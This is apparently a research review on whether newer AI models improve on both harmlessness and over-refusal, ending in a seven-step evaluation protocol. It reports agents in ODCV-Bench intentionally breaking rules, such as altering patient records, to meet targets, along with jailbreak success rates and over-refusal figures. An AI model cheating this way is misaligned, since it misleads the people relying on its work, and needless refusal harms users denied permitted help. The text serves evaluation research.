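In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Half of the prompts included an image. Human raters judged the harm of each response on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Older and newer model | Older | Newer |
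|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than their predecessors. They may have become less cautious, but the study included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether this helped users.

OpenAI and Ford and colleagues used different prompts and comparison models, which may explain why their results for GPT-5 seem to conflict. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on ordinary traffic, while Ford and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on adversarial prompts. Ford and colleagues also appear to have counted any harmful content as a successful attack. A model trained to give partial answers may do worse under that rule than one that refuses outright, even if its answers are rarely dangerous.

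The raters also changed, from a panel of 17 to one of 12, and the new panel didn't rate the old responses. A uniformly stricter panel would have raised all four families' scores, so uniform strictness can't be the whole explanation. But a panel that was stricter about partial answers could have affected GPT and Claude most.

The paper also gives two versions of the older models' results. For GPT-4o, the main text reports success rates of 7% for prompts with images and 4% for text alone, while the appendix gives 9% and 30%. The table above and the changes that the researchers report both use the appendix figures. With the main text's figures, the rises for GPT and Claude would be larger and Qwen's improvement would disappear.

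#### Agents under pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios that test whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and the agent can alter the other patients' records. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to meet the target and one that only makes the target attractive. A panel of four language models scored every run, and the violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent intentionally broke a rule.

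| Family | Versions | Older | Newer | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
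| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Of these changes, only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. Average severity clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, so those successors may have improved in a way that the violation rate doesn't measure.

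The increase for GPT may be slightly exaggerated. Li and colleagues did not let judges score their own runs, so three judges scored GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, while all four appear to have scored the predecessors. When four judges split two to two, the median can fall below the threshold, and removing one judge can raise it above. Including the excluded judge would move three runs for each new model below the threshold, cutting the increase to about 11 points for GPT and about 19 for Grok.

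ODCV-Bench doesn't score helpfulness, and its rules give a perfect safety score to an agent that refuses a task on ethical grounds. Weak agents can also have low violation rates. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest violation rate of the 12 current models but the third-highest average severity, because many of its runs were careless without being intentionally wrong. The study can therefore show that a successor became more willing to cheat, as Grok and GPT apparently did, but a lower violation rate doesn't show that a successor balances safety and helpfulness better.

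#### The trend across many developers

The testing company Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* of its safety benchmark, Phare, covers more than 50 models. Newer models are generally safer, but release date accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Newer generations are no more factually accurate, and they are no better at resisting misinformation or attacks that hide a request in an encoding. Giskard finds that larger models are worse at resisting encoded requests because they are better at decoding them. The analysis doesn't compare these trends with over-refusal, and a trend across different companies' models can't show that any one company's newer models improved on its older ones.

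### How a trade-off can disappear in the average

Differences in ability can hide the trade-off between safety and helpfulness when many developers' models are pooled, because a strong model can do well on both scores and a weak one badly on both. This could explain the near-zero correlations, even though one trade-off line explained 77% of the variation in Plaut's training experiment. That line corresponds to a correlation of about −0.88, close to the −0.893 that Nakao and Takemoto found within the Claude family. Plaut repeatedly retrained the same four models with one method, which mainly changed how cautious they were, and models from one developer also tend to have a lot in common.

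Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful answers and call the two "effectively orthogonal". But one model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Leaving it out of the published OR-Bench figures changes the correlation from almost zero to about −0.38. A correlation near zero doesn't show that developers have escaped the trade-off, and determining whether the trade-off has eased over time requires comparing older and newer models.

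The strongest evidence of a real outward shift in the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own study found one between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on sensitive chat requests, and Plaut's independent scores suggest another between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on agent tasks. The gain doesn't clearly extend to deliberate attacks, where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. It also may not have lasted, since Plaut's safety scores fell slightly from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and violations on ODCV-Bench rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

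Alibaba's small Qwen models also improved between versions 1.5 and 2.5 on questions that sound dangerous, though contamination could account for some of the gain. Meta's models improved on similar questions but not on text about demographic groups. For Anthropic and Google, the robot study suggests that successive models mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The study includes no Claude model after 4.6, so it can't be used to check what Anthropic reports about Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1. The evidence on Grok covers only harm, and the newer model was worse.

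## How to design an evaluation that would establish a real improvement

Each of the fixed-test studies lacked something needed for a firm conclusion. Some had no harmless requests, several used prompts that were already public, and few checked the grader against human judgments for every model. The seven steps below fill those gaps. A developer who claims only that a new model beats its predecessor on one test can skip step 4, but one who claims that the frontier has moved needs all seven.

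### Step 1: State the claim and the margins before the run

The evaluator first writes down a claim that the results could contradict, such as "On single English messages sent through the API with thinking on, model B refuses fewer harmless requests than model A, and its harmless response rate is at most 0.25 points lower." The plan also names the population of requests that the prompts represent and the dated harm policy that applies. These details are needed because evaluators often compare attack success rates that measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be invalid however many patients took part.

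The 0.25 points in the example is a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that people have agreed in advance to treat as negligible. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the scores can pick one that gives the answer they want. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a study of how well models hold on to correct answers when challenged, avoided this problem by fixing a margin of five points before the main runs and promising to report the result either way. The model trained with the study's method passed, with an interval from −1.5 to +6.1 points. The base model failed, with an interval from −28.8 to −13.5.

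A public registry is the best place for the plan. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of how models withhold medical help, registered eight hypotheses, the statistical tests and the corrections, and later listed its departures from the plan. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) kept dated entries in a private repository and offers the history on request. This is weaker because outsiders can't easily tell whether other plans existed. A developer with confidential details can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text.

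### Step 2: Combine three sources of prompts

A frozen private core set makes generations directly comparable over several years, but it can leak or become too easy. A fresh set, sealed until the day of the run, protects against leaks and can cover new threats. Its difficulty may differ from the last set's, so it can only be used to compare models tested on it together. Samples of real conversations show whether a gain carries over to ordinary use, but they contain few harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, finding 14,700 harmful ones means searching 14.7 million requests, so real samples are mainly useful for measuring over-refusal.

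The industry consortium MLCommons already does part of this. *AILuminate* (2025) describes drawing a practice set and a confidential official set, each of 12,000 prompts, at random from one pool, and holding more prompts in reserve to rotate in. Random drawing keeps the sets about equally difficult. But the reserve prompts age with the rest of the pool, so an evaluator would still have to write some new ones for each release.

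The evaluator should report all three sources separately and choose in advance which ones the verdict will depend on. The core and the fresh set together are a sensible choice. If the new model wins on the core but not on the fresh set, contamination is one possible explanation.

### Step 3: Run the old and new models together

Both models should answer the same prompts in the same week, and evaluators should record the exact version numbers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models without renaming them, and found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances.

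"Matched configurations" can mean giving both models the same system prompt or giving each the prompt its own product uses. An identical prompt isolates the effect of the model, while the product prompts show what customers will get. Both comparisons are worth running, with and without each model's deployed safeguards. A request that a classifier blocks counts as refused, and an answer from a fallback model gets its own label.

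Evaluators should report results separately for thinking on and thinking off. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. With thinking on, its answers to questions about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With thinking off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. Evaluators should also leave the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, at the setting customers use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that lowering it to reduce noise changes the behaviour being tested and can even increase the noise.

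A null test helps show whether the evaluation works. The same model answers every question twice, and the difference between its two scores should be zero apart from chance. Kaplan did this for 40 model versions. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded zero for two of them, as expected by chance.

The other check is a positive control, a change that the test ought to detect. Without one, a poor test can make a worse model look equally good. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) similarly warns that an insensitive drug trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" snapshots of its models, which have no harmlessness training, for its capability tests. An evaluator could secretly replace 0.5% of the new model's responses to harmful requests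 with harmful responses from one of these snapshots. The measured harmless response rate should then fall by about 0.5 points. If it hardly changes, the test can't support a margin of 0.25 points.

### Step 4: Vary caution and compare curves

Most assistants have no setting for caution, but an evaluator can get a similar effect with system prompts. The evaluator writes several, ranging from permissive to cautious, tests them on practice prompts, and runs both models with each one. The invented results below give the over-refusal rate, then the harmless response rate.

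| System prompt | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.2% / 97.0% | 0.1% / 97.4% |
| Neutral | 0.8% / 98.5% | 0.4% / 98.4% |
| Cautious | 3.0% / 99.3% | 1.5% / 99.3% |

With the neutral prompt alone, the new model is not a Pareto improvement, because its harmless response rate is 0.1 points lower. At an over-refusal rate of 0.4%, however, the curves show a harmless response rate of 98.4% for the new model and 97.5% for the old one. An operator could get the old model's result by using its permissive prompt for two thirds of requests, chosen at random, and its neutral prompt for the rest. Random mixing could achieve any point on the straight lines between a model's points, so it is fair to draw them.

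If the curves cross, the new model is better for some products and worse for others, and the developer should say which. To support a claim about the frontier, the developer must compare the new model with the best points of several older models.

The system prompts may suit one model better than the other. Using the same wording for both is simple, but it may favor the new model if the developer has spent months learning what works on it. Tailoring the wording to each model, with equal effort on both, is fairer but harder to verify. Real products also adjust prompts for particular models. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that it was quick to answer ambiguous technical questions and revised the claude.ai system prompt to address this.

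### Step 5: Grade blind, with several graders and human checks

The grader should see the responses in random order without the models' names. It may still recognise a model's style, so at least one grader should be another developer's model. MLCommons combines several graders and keeps their identities secret, because a developer with access to them could use them to filter its model's responses and get a perfect score.

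The plan must specify how to combine the graders' verdicts. A majority vote gives one answer, but reporting each grader's results separately shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of grader. Requiring the same verdict from every grader is the strictest option, and it makes sense for a claim that will influence regulation or large contracts.

People then label a sample of responses from each model. For AILuminate, three raters labelled each sampled response and the majority decided the label. A grader's biases do cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same both times, as Kaplan argues, and MLCommons makes a similar argument about its reference system. But graders often err differently on different models, so the evaluator has to measure the errors on each model and correct for them.

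Most of the remaining noise may come from the models rather than the grader. In Kaplan's experiments, the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so once the grader is good enough, money is better spent on more questions than on a better grader.

### Step 6: Score severity and usefulness

A harmless response rate counts a careless remark and a working plan for an attack as one failure each. Grading failures by severity separates them, and the evaluator can also require that the most severe failures not increase. These are rare, so a test can miss them. If a model produces none in 10,000 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

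Graders should also rate the usefulness of both models' answers to every harmless prompt, because a model can keep its over-refusal rate low even with vague answers. For harmful prompts, they can compare usefulness where both models answered safely. *IatroBench* also scores the harm done by withholding help, which neither of the two main rates measures. It gives a model the same medical scenario twice, once from a layperson and once from a physician. If the model tells the physician more, it had the information and withheld it from the layperson.

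### Step 7: Repeat the analysis under other policies and weights

Once the evaluator has labels for each response, they can easily repeat the calculation under an older harm policy or with a different mix of subjects. The plan should list these variants in advance so that nobody can choose among dozens of them later.

Anthropic's February figures show that the mix of languages can change how two models compare. On the standard prompts in all seven languages combined, Opus 4.6 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.5, and its harmless response rate was nearly the same. In English alone, Opus 4.6 was worse on both scores, with a harmless response rate of 99.11% against 99.48% and an over-refusal rate of 0.37% against 0.22%. Anthropic gives no margins of error by language, but a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the rise in over-refusal and probably not the fall in harmlessness.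 A company with only English-speaking customers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the overall figures.

### The decision rule

Let d_H be the new harmless response rate minus the old one, and d_R the old over-refusal rate minus the new one, so that a positive number is an improvement on either. Let m_H and m_R be the two margins. The claim passes if it meets both conditions:

1. Neither score is unacceptably worse. The 95% interval for d_H lies entirely above −m_H, and the one for d_R lies entirely above −m_R.
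2. At least one score is better. The 97.5% interval for d_H or d_R lies entirely above zero.

Condition 2 uses wider intervals because a developer gets two chances to find a gain. Pan (2013), in *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies*, calculates that two independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have a combined risk of 9.8%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk between the tests, which brings the combined risk back below 5%. Condition 1 needs no correction because both scores have to pass, and adding a second requirement can't make a false pass more likely. Pan describes the same joint standard for generic drugs, which should be superior in at least one respect and non-inferior in all.

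A developer can avoid correcting for multiple tests by naming in advance which score will improve. In *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children*, the plan for a hospital trial, the new approach succeeds only if its safety is non-inferior and children spend less time on intravenous antibiotics. The plan does not correct for running two tests, because the trial must pass both.

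Failing the rule doesn't prove the new model is worse, because the interval may be too wide. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, set a margin of 0.10 on its reward score, and four of its six variants failed. The variants ran on the same 15 tasks, and the researchers rightly call this a lack of statistical power rather than evidence of harm. A report should therefore distinguish three results: passed, worse by more than the margin, and inconclusive.

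A pass with a margin above zero is slightly weaker than a Pareto improvement, which allows no loss, so the report should include the margin with every pass.

#### Trying the rule on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

On Anthropic's harder prompts, over-refusal fell from 0.83% (±0.04) to 0.04% (±0.01). This improvement of 0.79 percentage points has a 97.5% interval from about 0.74 to 0.84, so Opus 4.6 easily meets condition 2. The harmless response rate fell from 99.28% to 99.18%, each ±0.04. The margin of error on the difference is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.06, so the loss is between 0.04 and 0.16 points.

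Opus 4.6 fails with a margin of zero, because the whole interval is on the wrong side of zero. It passes with a margin of 0.25 points, and would pass with any margin down to about 0.16.

The pass depends on the published margins of error, which may be too narrow because Anthropic made several versions of each prompt. Miller found that standard errors that account for groups of related prompts can be more than three times as large as simple ones. The table shows how larger standard errors would affect the result.

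| Standard errors | 95% interval for the change in harmless response rate | Margin of 0 | Margin of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −0.16 to −0.04 | Fails | Passes |
| Doubled | −0.21 to +0.01 | Fails | Passes |
| Tripled | −0.27 to +0.07 | Fails | Fails |

Most of the drop occurred with thinking on, where the rate fell from 99.42% to 99.25%. Without thinking, it went from 99.13% to 99.11%. With a margin of 0.20 percentage points and the published errors, Opus 4.6 would pass on the combined figures but fail with thinking on. All of these margins are illustrations chosen after the results were public, so they can't be used to certify Opus 4.6.

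### Who should set the margin

A margin of 0.25 percentage points allows 25 more harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests. Opus 4.5 gave 72 per 10,000 on the harder prompts, so for that model the margin allows an increase of about a third. Such an increase might be negligible for mild insults but hardly for help with weapons, so each group of subjects needs its own margin.

Developers know their models best, but they benefit from a wide margin. Over-refusal mostly affects customers, so they can reasonably help set the margin for it. The people a harmful answer might hurt are often not customers, so someone outside the company should set the margin for harmlessness, with advice from specialists in each subject. The European Medicines Agency likewise recommends consulting experts or patient representatives when clinical evidence is sparse.

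The draft guideline contains two other rules that would apply well here. Under the first, a company can't widen its margin because it expects advantages elsewhere, such as a treatment that is easier to take. Similarly, a developer could not justify more harmful answers by predicting far fewer refusals, though it could still argue afterwards that the trade was worthwhile. With equal numbers of both kinds of request, Opus 4.6 gave 10 more harmful answers per 10,000 than Opus 4.5 and 79 fewer needless refusals. Many people would accept that, but the developer should present it as a trade-off.

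The agency also objects to margins chosen because a trial of affordable size can meet them. AI researchers sometimes come close to doing this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a two-point margin for accuracy and notes that this is the smallest its paired comparisons can show. It advises users to choose a smaller margin if mistakes would have serious consequences for them. If nobody can afford a test large enough for the right margin, evaluators should report the result as inconclusive.

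Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of five successive models raised the share of harmful responses by 0.25 percentage points, the share would rise from 0.72% to 1.97%, even though every model could pass a comparison with its predecessor. Each new model should therefore also be compared with a fixed older model, with one margin for the total loss.

### How many prompts the test needs

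For two rates p₁ and p₂ that differ by δ, the number of independent prompts per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing a harmful share of 1.0% from 0.7% takes about 14,700 prompts per model. The harmless side needs a separate set of prompts, equally large if its rates are similar. An evaluation using Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 percentage points.

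#### What pairing saves

If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both succeed or both fail say nothing about which model is better, and removing them removes noise. Suppose that the correlation between the models' failures is 0.5. In 10,000 prompts, both models would then give a harmful answer to about 42, only the old model to 58, and only the new one to 28. The comparison rests on the 58 and the 28, and the number of prompts needed falls to about 7,500. (Miller's own example with a correlation of 0.5 puts the reduction in variance at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

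Models also answer the same prompt differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of answers and found that in paired comparisons this randomness usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. In an example from Miller with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance of one model's score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats in that example can reduce it by more than two thirds, so repeats can't fully replace new prompts.

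#### Why translations are not independent

A model that misjudges a request in English will often misjudge it in French as well, so the translation adds less information than a new request. Miller measured this on a test with 250 maths questions in ten languages. The simple standard error was 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

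If every group has m prompts with correlation r, the required number of prompts grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

Miller's figures imply an r of about 0.28. With seven languages, as in Anthropic's standard test, the factor is about 2.7.

| Design | Harmful prompts per model |
|---|---|
| Independent prompts, unpaired | 14,700 |
| Independent prompts, paired, correlation 0.5 | 7,500 |
| Seven languages, unpaired | 39,700 (5,700 requests) |
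| Seven languages, paired, correlation 0.5 | 20,100 (2,900 requests) |

The correlation in refusal tests may be quite different, so the evaluator should estimate it from a pilot. Several stylistic versions of one prompt need the same treatment. *evalci* (2026), an open software library, can do the paired and grouped calculations.

Showing non-inferiority can take even more prompts. If both models have a true harmful-answer rate of 0.7%, an unpaired test with a margin of 0.25 points needs about 17,500 prompts. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* notes, for clinical trials, that two independent tests with 80% power each have only a 64% chance of both succeeding. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 23,000 prompts.

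Using harder prompts is the easiest way to reduce the number of prompts needed. If the two rates were 10% and 7% instead of 1.0% and 0.7%, about 1,350 unpaired prompts would be enough. The evaluator would still need some ordinary prompts, since a difference on very hard requests may not hold on common ones.

### Cost, withdrawn models and secrecy

Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. The core of the protocol runs 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts on two models, in two thinking modes, with safeguards on and off, for a total of 240,000 responses. In February, Anthropic ran 140,000 harder prompts on four models in two modes, for more than a million responses. The system prompts in step 4 can be tested on a smaller random sample.

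People's time is harder to find. MLCommons needed three main suppliers to produce its 24,000 prompts. If three people each label 1,200 responses from each side of the test for both models, they will produce 14,400 labels. At two minutes per label, that would take one person about twelve weeks of full-time work. A large developer could manage this, but most university groups would find it difficult.

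Once a model is withdrawn, evaluators may have only its saved answers. They can regrade these, as they can the raw responses of 26 models to prompts by Cui and colleagues, but they should limit their claim to the prompts and configuration that produced the answers. The developer should therefore run each model on several sealed prompt sets before retiring it.

Keeping the prompts secret protects them but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. MLCommons publishes 10% of its practice set, provides the rest on request and never releases the official set. Readers can see what kind of prompt it uses, but they have to trust the scores. An evaluator could also publish a hash of the sealed prompts before the run, then publish the prompts once it retires them. In the meantime, a second organisation could repeat the grading under a confidentiality agreement. Some harmful prompts and responses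 are too dangerous ever to publish, so only a second trusted grader can check the scores for those.

### Who could run it

No existing programme covers all seven steps. AILuminate comes closest on private prompts and consistent rules. The AILuminate family now has 59,624 test prompts and has covered 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. But AILuminate's safety test uses only prompts that invite a harmful response, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. MLCommons may exclude a developer that trains a system to refuse the listed topics, but a milder increase in caution would raise the score.

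AILuminate's grades are also too broad for comparing generations. "Good" covers systems with 0.5 to 1.5 times a reference system's share of harmful answers, so a successor could give nearly three times as many harmful answers as its predecessor and keep the same grade. The reference will change as small open models improve. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which tests resistance to attacks, omits the models' names from its published results, so readers can't follow a model family from one release to the next.

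HELM Safety, from Stanford, has the opposite strengths. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HELM Safety* with five public tests and 24 models. It now holds individual responses from 81 models to the XSTest questions of Röttger and colleagues and to the 400 harmful requests in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Anyone can therefore make a paired comparison on both harmful and harmless requests. But the tests are small and nearly saturated. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists XSTest scores between 0.95 and 0.99 for six leading models. Newer models are also missing because HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

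Evaluators with inside access could switch safeguards off, run retired models and sample real conversations on the developer's own machines, which the public programmes can't do. So far, evaluators have mostly used such access for other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 for misaligned behaviour, while Anthropic ran the harmlessness and over-refusal tests itself.

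| | AILuminate | HELM Safety | Evaluators with inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures over-refusal | No | Yes, on 250 questions | Possible, but not their usual task |
| Private prompts | Yes | No | Possible |
| Deployed safeguards | Only as the developer supplies them | Runs XSTest without a system prompt | Can test with and without |
| Retired models | No, unless already tested | Saved responses only | If the developer keeps them |
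| Individual responses public | No | Yes | Depends on the agreement |

The most practical arrangement would be for a body like MLCommons to hold the prompts, add an equal number of harmless prompts and publish the margins, while evaluators with inside access run the models. Retired prompts and responses could then go into a public archive like HELM's. Neither would be fully independent, since developers take part in MLCommons' working group and inside evaluators need the developer's permission. Publicly registering the plan and committing to publish any result would limit the influence of both.

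### A one-page reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence naming both models, the population of requests and the expected change |
| Registration | Date and location of the plan, and every departure from it |
| Margins | m_H and m_R for each group of subjects, who set them and why |
| Harm policy | Version and date, and any older policy also applied |
| Prompts | Number of prompts and of independent groups in the core, fresh and real-use sets, for harmful and harmless requests |
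| Exposure | Who has seen the prompts, and results of any contamination checks |
| Configurations | Exact model versions, dates of the runs, system prompts, thinking modes and temperature |
| Safeguards | On or off, with shares of requests refused, blocked and rerouted |
| Graders | Models and versions, human-labelled sample size, and error rates for each tested model |
| Test checks | Results of the null test and the positive control |
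| Harmless response rate | Old, new, paired difference, 95% and 97.5% intervals, and correlation between the models |
| Over-refusal rate | The same figures |
| Severity and usefulness | Number of responses at each severity level, and average usefulness on prompts common to both models |
| Curves | Both scores for every system prompt, for each model |
| Variants | Verdict under each alternative policy, subject mix, language and grader |
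| Verdict | Passed, worse by more than the margin, or inconclusive, with the margins stated |
| Access | What others can inspect or regrade, and when the prompts will become public |
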